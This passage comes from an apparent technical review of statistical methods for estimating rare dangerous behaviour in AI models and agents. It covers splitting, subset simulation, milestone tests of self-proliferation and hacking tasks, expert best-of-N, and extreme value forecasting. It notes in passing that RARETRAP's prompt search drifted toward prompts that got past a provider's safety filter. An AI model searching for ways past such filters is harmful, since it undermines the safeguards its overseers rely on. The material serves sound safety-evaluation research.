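Training a copy takes 38,400 outputs. At the $10 that AISI pays for an average hacking attempt, this would cost $384,000 per task, compared with $30 million for three million naive attempts. Keeping the importance weights usable over such long attempts is a bigger problem than the cost. If the training worked, the evaluator would also have created a model that often completes the dangerous task.

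## Splitting: continuing from the attempts that get furthest

In splitting, the evaluator runs many attempts, saves the states of those that get furthest, and starts new runs from them. Every sample comes from the original model, so splitting needs neither token-by-token weights nor a copy trained to succeed. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for simulating particles passing through a thick shield. Almost no simulated particle gets through, so they replaced each one that got partway with several copies that continued independently.

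### A product of more common steps

Suppose an attempt can succeed only by reaching a series of levels in order, and that level K, the last, is success itself. Any attempt that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1. The probability of reaching level 2 is therefore the probability of reaching level 1 times the probability of going on from there. Applying this to every level gives

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(level K, given level K − 1)

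Six factors of 0.1, for example, multiply to one in a million, and each of them is large enough to measure by ordinary sampling. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, uses fixed levels to study failures of wireless networks. With 1,000 runs per level, the procedure is:

1. Start 1,000 attempts and run each until it reaches level 1 or ends.
2. Record the share that reached level 1, and save the complete state of each of those attempts at that moment.
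3. Draw 1,000 times at random from the saved states, with repeats, and continue each draw with fresh randomness until it reaches level 2 or ends.
4. Do the same for every later level, then multiply the recorded shares.

A share measured from M independent runs has a squared relative error of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM), where pₖ is the true probability of passing that level. For a product, the squared relative errors approximately add up. With six levels of probability 0.1 and 1,000 runs each,

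(relative error)² ≈ 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054

so the relative error is about 23%. Naive sampling needs about 18 million attempts for the same precision, compared with 6,000 runs here, most of which start partway through.

The spacing of the levels affects the error, but it doesn't have to be exact. Three levels of probability 0.01 with 2,000 runs each would give an error of 39%, while twelve easier levels with 500 runs each would again give about 23%. The formula understates the error when runs share ancestors, because it treats them as independent. For example, if all the runs at level 5 descend from three of the original attempts, they share whatever those three did early on.

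### Adaptive levels and subset simulation

Splitting with fixed levels can fail if one level is harder than the evaluator expected. If the chance of passing a level is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, there is a 37% chance that all of 1,000 runs fail, which makes the estimate zero. López therefore keeps starting runs at each level until enough have passed or the budget runs out, which introduces a small bias.

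Adaptive splitting instead sets each level after seeing the results. The evaluator scores the unfinished attempts and puts the next level at the score that the best tenth have reached. Every factor except the last is then about 0.1, and the unknown is the number of levels needed to reach success.

Sometimes all the randomness is in an input, such as the load on a bridge or the prompt given to a model, and there is no half-finished attempt to continue. Au and Beck's subset simulation (2001) handles this case by making small random changes to the inputs with the highest scores:

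1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution and score the results.
2. Set a threshold that the best 100 reach, and keep those 100.
3. Extend each of the 100 into a chain by repeatedly proposing a slightly changed input. The rule for proposing changes preserves the original distribution. If the new input falls below the threshold, the chain stays where it was and counts the old input again.
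4. When the chains contain 1,000 inputs in total, set a higher threshold at their best tenth, and repeat until the next threshold would pass the target.

If this takes k thresholds and a share s of the final 1,000 inputs reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1ᵏ × s. If the chains barely move, the 1,000 inputs are near-copies of the same 100, which can make the estimate unreliable.

### Successes that look unpromising early on

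All these versions depend on the score that ranks attempts. The ideal score for an unfinished attempt is its chance of eventually succeeding, which nobody knows. A practical score only has to put attempts in roughly the right order.

In the earlier example, the two routes to success have probabilities of 1 in 10 million and 9 in 10 million. Suppose the score climbs steadily on the rarer route, but stays at the bottom on the other until the attempt suddenly succeeds. In a test with 1,000 runs per level, there is only a 0.09% chance that any of the first 1,000 runs suddenly succeeds, and all later runs continue from attempts already on the steady route. The estimate is almost always ten times too low, as with a proposal that misses a route, and repeating the test rarely reveals the error.

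Liu and colleagues measured how much the score matters when a model writes toxic stories. They used weighted ensemble sampling, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind. The method keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, each with a weight. At regular checkpoints it sorts them into bins, gives every occupied bin the same number of copies, and divides each bin's total weight equally among its copies. If 95 of 100 equally weighted texts are in an unpromising bin and 5 are in a promising one, each bin gets 50 copies. Each copy then has a weight of 0.019 in the unpromising bin and 0.001 in the promising one. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that are toxic.

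Because the dull bin keeps its weight and some of its texts, the estimate is right on average even if the evaluator chooses the bins badly, though a bad choice makes it vary more between runs. For one story opening, about a million naive samples from a small model, TinyStories-33M, gave a toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The table compares ways of sorting the unfinished stories, over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. Its last column shows how many naive samples it takes to match one of the method's samples.

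| Basis for the bins | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Value of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| The model's activations at first, toxicity later | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

Sorting by toxicity alone was worse than not splitting at all, even though 97% of the final stories were toxic. A toxicity score measures how toxic a text already is, and after a few words most stories look equally harmless. The activations of the model writing the story apparently contain more information about how it will end. *Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* addresses the same problem by making its intermediate targets depend on the final outcome (*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2024).

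The gain is still modest. The best version's standard deviation is one and a half times the rate it estimates, and a similar way of using activations gained nothing over naive sampling. The average estimates look accurate, but the reference rate is too imprecise to confirm how accurate they are, since it is based on about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%. The proposal methods in the comparison did no better than naive sampling, which would have a standard deviation of 2.9 with the same budget, compared with 4.3 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 3.7 for a method based on that of Angell and colleagues.

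Liu and colleagues also put harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For disinformation, where the reference rate was 2.6%, estimates from the best version of splitting had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points over five runs, compared with the roughly 0.50 expected from naive sampling. For illegal goods, where the rate was 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 points with splitting and 0.16 with naive sampling. Splitting therefore seems to have helped only with the rarer event, though five runs are too few to say by how much. Like the experiments on toxic stories, these measure harmful text, not an agent's ability to complete a task.

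### Moving inputs towards the event

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, starts from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a small surrogate model represents tokens, and the nearest token to each point becomes part of the prompt. The tokens need not form a sensible sentence. RARETRAP scores each answer by its length or repetitiveness, so the evidence concerns wasteful outputs, not hazardous tasks.

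With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the first threshold was 878 tokens, the length reached by the top tenth of answers to the first 1,000 prompts. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000. Using 3,700 prompts, this gives an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary prompts would produce about one answer that reached the target.

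The prompts and answers also changed as the behaviour became more severe. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first prompts to Sonnet but only about 30% by the fourth level, because the chains had moved towards prompts that got past it. In nearly all the answers that reached the limit, GPT-5.4 had used the whole budget on hidden reasoning and produced no visible text.

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct counting in four configurations, and in each the average of five runs fell within the direct count's 95% interval. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, and none of their 42 estimates is below 2 in 10,000. In 16 of the 40 estimates for open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so splitting was unnecessary.

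The rates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B's estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in ordinary use. Tied scores can also cause errors. If 15% of inputs reach a threshold because many answers have the same score, but the method counts that step as 10%, the estimate is a third too low.

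Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations instead of its prompts. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare but harmless tokens. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event happens when the score reaches zero. At each level, their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), keeps the highest-scoring 40% of 2,000 activations and copies them to bring the total back to 2,000. It then moves every copy through 900 small random steps without letting its score fall below the level. Because each level keeps 40%, estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

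These steps require a formula for how common each activation is, so Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to 65,536 activations from ordinary inputs. Splitting then estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability on real inputs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

Besides objecting to Wu and Hilton's use of true rates to adjust the estimates, Parulekar and Liu show that the choice of loss can decide which method wins. For a true rate p and an estimate e, their loss is

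∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt, taken between e and p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given factor, and a larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. Weighting the losses makes an error of a given factor count about equally for common and rare tokens. The table gives averages over the eight input distributions and includes QLD, the strongest earlier method, for comparison.

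| Loss | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About symmetric (α = 1.5) | GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| | QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

QLD scores better on the harsher loss because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS's advantage on the symmetric loss comes mostly from the rarest tokens, and the advantage was no longer consistent after Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference rates.

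Its worst errors came from the fitted distribution. With hexadecimal inputs, fitting a bell curve made the estimates for 11 of 12 tokens at least 1,000 times too low. The default distribution, which makes extreme activations more common, made one estimate too low by that much. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because repeated estimates for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%, while the errors ranged from a factor of 5 to over 1,000 across tokens. An estimate for the two-layer model took about 400 seconds, compared with just over one second for QLD.

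### Rewriting whole outputs

The Markov chain Monte Carlo method of Dorman and colleagues has no levels, but it also works towards a rare event through less extreme ones. It samples outputs from a series of tilted distributions:

tilted probability = original probability × exp(b × score) / Z(b)

A larger b favours higher scores, and Z(b) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To sample from a tilted distribution, the method cuts an output at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result. In an example from Dorman and colleagues, the score measures how difficult a text is to read. A rewrite that raises the score from −3.86 to 2.26 is always accepted. The next rewrite would lower the score to 0.91, so it has an 87% chance of being accepted, but in the example it is rejected.

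The last stage combines the samples from all the tilted distributions. It solves for the unknown constants Z(b) together, so that the overlapping samples are consistent, and then reweights the outputs to the original distribution. Each output's original probability cancels out of its weight, leaving only the score and the constants, so an evaluator doesn't need token probabilities.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on 100-token stories from TinyStories-8M, using about as many tokens as it took to generate 4.2 million ordinary stories. They report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, and call this a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. Direct sampling can't check a probability that small. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues expect these estimates to be correct only to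 an order of magnitude. They leave safety-related scores and larger models to future work, so their results are evidence about unusual text rather than hazardous abilities.

Their extreme examples show that such a search favors whatever raises the score. The readability index rises with word length, and many of the highest-scoring stories were highly repetitive. In one, the model wrote a name and then repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. If the score were an imperfect measure of progress on a hacking task, the same kind of search could end up with mostly attempts that only appear to be making progress.

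The four methods estimate different quantities and need different access to the model:

| Work | What is random | Rates estimated | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The answer to a fixed prompt | About 1 in 80,000 to 4% | Continuing a partial answer, plus activations for the best results |
| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt, and for the two commercial models also the answer | 2 in 10,000 to 100% | Prompts and answers only |
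| Parulekar and Liu | The input, through the activations it produces | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | The model's activations and output weights |
| Dorman and colleagues | The answer to a fixed prompt | Down to about 10⁻¹⁴ | Continuing a partial answer |

Someone with only ordinary access to a commercial model can use RARETRAP. Dorman and colleagues say their method also works through standard interfaces, but the interface must let the user cut an answer short and have the model continue it, which not every provider allows.

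### Splitting an agent's attempt

None of these experiments splits an agent's attempt at a task, though doing so could save a lot of money. AISI pays $10 for an average hacking attempt. At that price, the 6,000 runs needed in the ideal case would cost at most $60,000, while 18 million naive attempts would cost $180 million.

The evaluator would have to save an attempt completely and resume it many times with fresh randomness, as López requires of a simulator. For an agent working in a virtual machine, the saved state includes the conversation so far, the files, the memory and the running programs, all of which existing software can copy. For a simulated company network, the evaluator needs a snapshot of every machine at the same moment. The evaluator can't copy a live website or a person who has just answered the agent's email. An outside tester may also be unable to save a commercial model's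 hidden reasoning, so the resumed attempt would differ from the original. The model must also reach the saved states by itself, because success rates measured from states the evaluator has prepared can't generally be used in the product.

Judging progress is probably harder than copying machines. An agent that quickly takes over an unimportant computer may seem closer to succeeding than one that is still mapping the network, even if only the second is likely to reach the target. An evaluator could test a progress score on an easier task, where successes are common, by checking whether attempts with high early scores succeed more often. Parulekar and Liu similarly tuned their method on tokens that were common enough to count directly. But a score that works on easy tasks may fail on hard ones, especially if those require a different approach.

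Splitting may help little on some tasks. Suppose a model always completes five preparatory steps and then has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the idea that an exploit depends on. The first five factors are all 1 and the last is still one in a million, so splitting only avoids repeating the preparation. To do better, the evaluator would need a way to tell which failed attempts came closest to the idea.

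## Milestone tests of agents

The milestone method lets an evaluator test how an agent would handle the last stage of a dangerous task without waiting for the agent to reach it. The evaluator divides the task into steps, sets up the environment as if the agent had already completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it completes the next. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) and applied it to self-proliferation, which includes tasks such as setting up an AI system's own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Because they measured an agent's ability to complete hazardous tasks rather than how often a model writes harmful text, their results bear more directly on dangerous capabilities than any experiment on refusals or rare words.

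As in splitting, the evaluator multiplies the measured rates to estimate p for the whole task. Splitting continues from states the model has reached by itself, but Phuong and colleagues started each milestone from a human-written solution to the earlier ones. They could therefore test the last milestone even on an agent that had never passed the first.

### Ten failures at each of four milestones

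Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse one of Phuong and colleagues' results. On a task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at all four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had given each milestone's success rate a uniform prior. After ten failures, the mean for each rate is 1/12, and the mean for the whole task is (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 20,700. Phuong and colleagues published an upper limit below 1 in 2,700. Given the priors, the true rate for the whole task has a 97.5% probability of being below that limit.

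The same forty failures also give a confidence bound that needs no prior. If the four success rates are p₁ to p₄ and the runs are independent, the chance of forty failures is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰

The bound is the largest value of p₁p₂p₃p₄ for which this chance is still at least 2.5%. The product is largest when the four rates are equal, which gives (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 and p = 8.8%. The bound for a complete trial is therefore p⁴, or 1 in 16,600.

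This is about six times lower than the published limit, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the published limit depends on the uniform priors.

Forty failed runs of the whole task would give the same equation, (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, but p would be the success rate for the whole task, so the bound would be 8.8%. Testing by milestones lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,460 for the same number of failures.

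### Where the factor of 1,460 comes from

Engineers who test the safety systems of nuclear power stations face a similar problem, because they can sometimes access only one component at a time. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) work out what such tests can show about the whole system. They don't assume that software components fail independently, since the same unusual input can make several programs fail at once.

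Multiplying components' failure rates can greatly underestimate the failure rate of a system that fails only if all its components fail. In the worst case, the components all fail on exactly the same inputs, so a test of any one component is as informative as a test of the whole system. A total of N component tests without a failure then gives the same bound as N tests of the system, however the engineers divide the tests between components.

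A task that requires passing every milestone has the same structure, with passing a milestone taking the place of a component failing. Unless the evaluator makes an assumption about how the milestones are related, forty failed attempts support an upper bound no lower than 8.8%. The whole factor of 1,460 comes from assuming that rates measured separately can be multiplied.

This assumption fails if a hidden cause decides the result of every attempt in a campaign, as in the earlier example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. Suppose the cause favours success with probability r. An evaluator who tests two milestones in separate campaigns finds a success rate of r at each and multiplies them to get r². But an agent that has passed the first milestone must be in a favourable campaign, so it is certain to pass the second, and its true rate of completing both is r. If r is 8.8%, the evaluator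 estimates 0.8% when the true rate is 8.8%. With four milestones, the estimate falls to 1 in 16,600, while the true rate is still 8.8%.

Such complete dependence is unlikely, but even slight dependence can invalidate the bound. If a hidden cause guaranteed success in 1% of campaigns, the success rate for the whole task would be at least 1%, 166 times the bound. Ten runs at each milestone would probably not reveal that cause.

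### Comparing milestone estimates with complete runs

The Gemini record can't show whether the method works, because nobody knows the true success rate. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on easier tasks, where they could measure the rate directly.

The approximate formula used for splitting implies that N runs at each milestone never give a larger variance than N complete runs. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so the probability p of completing the task is 1 in 400. A hundred runs at each milestone estimate p with a relative error of about 62%, compared with 200% for a hundred complete runs. Both methods take a similar amount of computation, since each milestone run covers only part of the task.

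Højmark and colleagues tested for bias by measuring agents' ability to complete ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a script or following clues through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the researchers chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before. The agents used GPT-4o or, on some easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For every task, the researchers ran 100 complete attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. They started attempts at later milestones from the agent's own successful runs, as in splitting, instead of from human-written solutions.

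They graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict way required the correct answer at every milestone, in order. The other required only a correct final answer, which is what usually matters in practice.

| Task | Complete runs, every milestone correct | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate (97.5%) | Complete runs, final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
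| Debug a script | 30% | 36% | 45% | 40% |
| Time to run to the Moon at marathon pace | 20% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 67% | 75% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 38% | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 46% | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 73% | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 27% | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| Volume of freon | 58% | 56% | 65% | 91% |
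| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 97% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate fell within the estimate's interval on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was the program task, where the measured rate of 1% came from a single success. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the upper limit on seven tasks. On two of those seven, the marathon and Collatz tasks, it exceeded the limit by two percentage points or less, which could easily be chance in a hundred runs. It exceeded the limit by about 30 points or more on the scavenger hunt and by 26 points on the freon task, and gaps that large are unlikely to be chance.

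Most of these rates are so high that an evaluator wouldn't need the milestone method to estimate them. So although the experiment shows that the method can be biased even on tasks that suit it, it provides little evidence about how large the bias is when success is very rare.

### Other routes and prepared states

The milestone method estimates only the probability that an agent succeeds by passing every milestone in order, so it leaves out successes reached in other ways. In the scavenger hunt, 79 complete runs ended with the correct answer, but only 46 of them had given the correct answer at every milestone, and the method did not account for the other 33.

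An agent can miss a milestone and still succeed at the task. It may skip a step, guess the step's result or forget to report it. In the marathon task, the designers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. An agent may also submit a wrong intermediate answer and correct it later, but a milestone run ends at the wrong answer and counts as a failure.

The method suits tasks whose steps have a fixed order better than tasks that can be done in several ways. One of DeepMind's tasks required an agent to download software, create a Bitcoin wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to see how these steps could be done in another order. Another task was to build a web product, and its milestones put signing up for an online data service before installing some software, although either could come first. On open-ended tasks, the designers are even less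 likely to foresee every route.

Unforeseen routes matter more when the expected route is very unlikely to work. Suppose a task has five milestones with a success rate of 1 in 10 each, so the estimated success rate for the whole task is 1 in 100,000. If the agent also finds a shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, the true rate is about a hundred times the estimate. On a task where the agent usually succeeds by the expected route, the same shortcut would hardly change the success rate.

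The starting state can also bias the estimate in either direction. In the program task, only seven of the hundred runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Continuing from these gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers reran the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate for the whole task rose about 40-fold to 4.3%, above the measured rate under either way of grading.

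One likely reason is that mistakes in a model's context lead to more mistakes, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In an experiment from the paper on long sequences of simple steps, Gemma 3 12B performed much better when it could see fewer of its previous turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. A clean, human-written history could therefore make an agent look more capable than it would be after several hours of its own work. This may matter less for newer models, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the same research found self-conditioning disappears when models reason before answering. A human-written solution can also hurt an agent, for example if it is organised in a way the agent wouldn't have chosen.

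Even when the product is unreliable, the separate milestones help to explain why an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, used checkpoints to show that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed to reach a state that it needed to reuse later in one task. Its low success rate on the task had suggested that it was bad at reusing that state.

### Counting an expert's help in bits

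If an agent fails every run at a milestone, the naive estimate for the whole task is zero. For this situation Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N, in which a human expert helps the agent and the evaluator measures how much help it needed. At each step of the task:

1. The model writes N candidates for its next message.
2. The evaluator sorts them by the probability that the model assigns to each, with the most likely first.
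3. The expert picks the first candidate on the list that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

Picking the candidate in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. This is 1 bit for the first candidate, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. The formula comes from information theory, where identifying an item of probability q takes −log₂(q) bits. The method gives position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), and these probabilities add up to 1 over all positions. To estimate the success rate, the evaluator multiplies them over all the steps:

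p ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

Højmark and colleagues point out that this resembles importance sampling. The expert's choices act as a proposal, and 1/(i(i + 1)) replaces the importance weight. But the formula uses neither of the two probabilities that determine a true importance weight. If almost any message would make progress, the expert changes very little, so the weight should be close to 1, whereas the formula never gives more than 1/2.

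These halvings compound quickly. In the doubling task, the agent submits the number 1 and then repeatedly doubles it. The agent succeeded in 96% of complete runs, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%, the result of eight steps at 1 bit each (1/256). With thirty routine steps, the estimate for an agent that never fails would be about one in a billion.

The problem is less serious at difficult steps. If one candidate in ten would make progress and the list is in random order, the right factor is 0.1. The formula gives 0.083 on average, provided the list is long enough. Most of the error therefore comes from steps that are easy for the agent.

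No other way of converting bits into probabilities can solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world". Each step adds at least 1 bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough added steps, the easy task needs as many bits of help as a hard one, so the same number of bits would have to correspond to two very different success rates.

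The researchers tried expert best-of-N on the same ten tasks, with three runs per task and 16 candidates per step. All ten estimates were too low, even though the researchers left failed runs out of the averages, which raises the estimates. The estimates also had little relation to the measured rates. For the freon task, the estimate was 0.2%, while the rate measured from complete runs was 91%.

A more natural factor is the share of candidates that would make progress. When the researchers used this instead, the estimate for the doubling task rose to 98%, but the freon estimate reached only 24%. This version still assumes that an agent can't recover from a message that makes no progress. It also requires an expert to judge every candidate, which would take a lot of time on a long task.

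Expert help may still be useful for discovering what an agent can do, even though the number of bits can't be used as a success rate. Such help can be given on tasks without clear milestones, and it can bring out behaviour that ordinary runs would almost never show.

### What a failure erases

So far, p has been the chance that an agent completes the whole task in one trial. In a campaign, the risk also depends on whether the agent has to start again from the beginning after a failure or can keep the milestones it has passed and retry the next one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much this affects the risk.

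In their model, an agent must pass k milestones in a fixed order and has B attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, it can finish only with k successes in a row. There are B − k + 1 places where such a run could begin, and each has a probability of at most p₁p₂…pₖ, so

P(the agent finishes within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ

If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts:

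P(the agent finishes within B attempts) ≤ C(B, k) × p₁p₂…pₖ

C(B, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B. With four milestones and 100 attempts, the multiplier is 97 if a failure erases all progress and about 3.9 million if it erases none.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the Gemini record to find how many attempts a campaign can include before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The forty failures bound p₁p₂p₃p₄ at 1 in 16,600, so the multiplier can be at most 166. If every failure resets the task, that allows 169 attempts, and a more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the multiplier is 126 for nine attempts and 210 for ten, so the simple bound allows only nine, while the more exact calculation allows ten.

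Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 8.8% of the time and makes 169 attempts at milestones in total. If each failure sends it back to the start, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing the task. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing is over 99.9%.

More testing also helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. For each record, the table gives the number of attempts for which the risk stays under 1%. These figures use the simple bound when progress resets and the exact calculation when the agent keeps it.

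| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts allowed, every failure resets the task | Attempts allowed, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

For a task with four milestones, doubling the number of tests eventually multiplies the number of attempts that can be allowed by about 16 if failures reset the task, but only by about 2 if they don't. To keep the risk from a million attempts below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need to observe about 1,200 failures if the task resets and 16 million if it doesn't. Many tasks fall in between. If progress is saved only at the halfway point, the required number of failures grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts.

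An evaluator therefore has to decide how much a failure would set back a real attacker. A failed login might alert the defenders and force the attacker to start over, but a stolen password may keep working after many later failures. Attackers who work on their own machines can also save the state after every success and return to it after a failure, as an evaluator does in splitting. For a task such as developing an exploit offline, it seems safer to assume the agent keeps its progress.

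### The untested assumption

Both bounds allow an agent to adapt, use its memory and take advice from a user. But they require that its chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than the rate in the test, whatever has happened so far, and that there is no other route to the goal. An agent that learns from its failures could break the first condition, and so could a hidden cause shared by several attempts.

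Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between prepared and real states the transport assumption, and note that the milestone runs don't test it. They therefore present their figures for Gemini as a calculation conditional on that assumption, not as a finding about how safe the models were.

An evaluator can partly check the assumption by letting the agent work through the early milestones itself, then comparing its success rate on later milestones from the states it reached with its rate from prepared states. This check was impossible on the "Implement paper" task, even for the second milestone, because neither model ever passed the first without help.

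## Forecasting the worst query from a small test set

The milestone method estimates how often a model succeeds at one chosen task. Once a model is in public use, the danger may come from a query that no tester thought of. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to use measurements on tested queries to forecast how dangerous the worst unseen query will be. They measured what a model writes or which answer it picks, and did not test whether an agent can complete a hazardous task.

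### Three families of extremes

Engineers who design flood defences face a similar problem. They may have fifty years of records but need to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. They use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.

The central theorem of extreme value theory concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. The maximum tends to rise with n, so we rescale it by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, both of which may depend on n. If the rescaled maximum converges to a fixed distribution as n grows, and that distribution isn't a single point, it must belong to one of three families. The family depends on the survival function S(x), the probability that a draw exceeds x.

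| Family | Condition on the tail | Example | Level that 1 draw in 100 exceeds | Level that 1 in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | S(t + x·g(t))/S(t) approaches e^(−x) as t nears the top of the range, for some positive function g | S(x) = e^(−x) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet | S(tx)/S(t) approaches x^(−c) as t grows, for some c > 0 | S(x) = 1/x² | 10 | 100 |
| Reversed Weibull | There is an upper limit L, and S(L − tx)/S(L − t) approaches x^c as t shrinks to 0, for some c > 0 | S(x) = 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

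In the Gumbel family, the tail shrinks roughly exponentially, as it does for a bell curve. Fréchet tails are heavier and have no upper limit, while reversed Weibull tails end at a finite maximum. Some distributions meet none of the three conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Even when it does apply, someone who has seen only the 1-in-100 level needs to know the family before extrapolating to the 1-in-10,000 level.

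### Three measures of risk

Queries that have drawn only harmless answers can still differ in elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues use these differences to make their forecasts. They forecast three quantities for n future queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
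- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n queries once.

All three forecasts use the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. That probability is the forecast for worst-query risk. For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues find the n at which it equals the threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. For aggregate risk, they draw many elicitation probabilities at random, taking the common ones from the test set and the rare ones from the forecast, and put them into the formula for attempts with unequal success rates.

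### Fitting the line

Probabilities can't exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, from very negative when p is near 0 to very positive when p is near 1. Their "Gumbel-tail method" assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, for which

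S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the distribution's location and β its spread. For high scores the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε. The logarithm of S is then close to −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line in ψ. The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all queries that would score above each.
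3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries.

To find the score Q that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b where this one has log n + b, apparently a slip in the text. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the main later test of the method, give the version derived here. Converting the score back to a probability gives

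−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

The slope a is negative, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor below 1.

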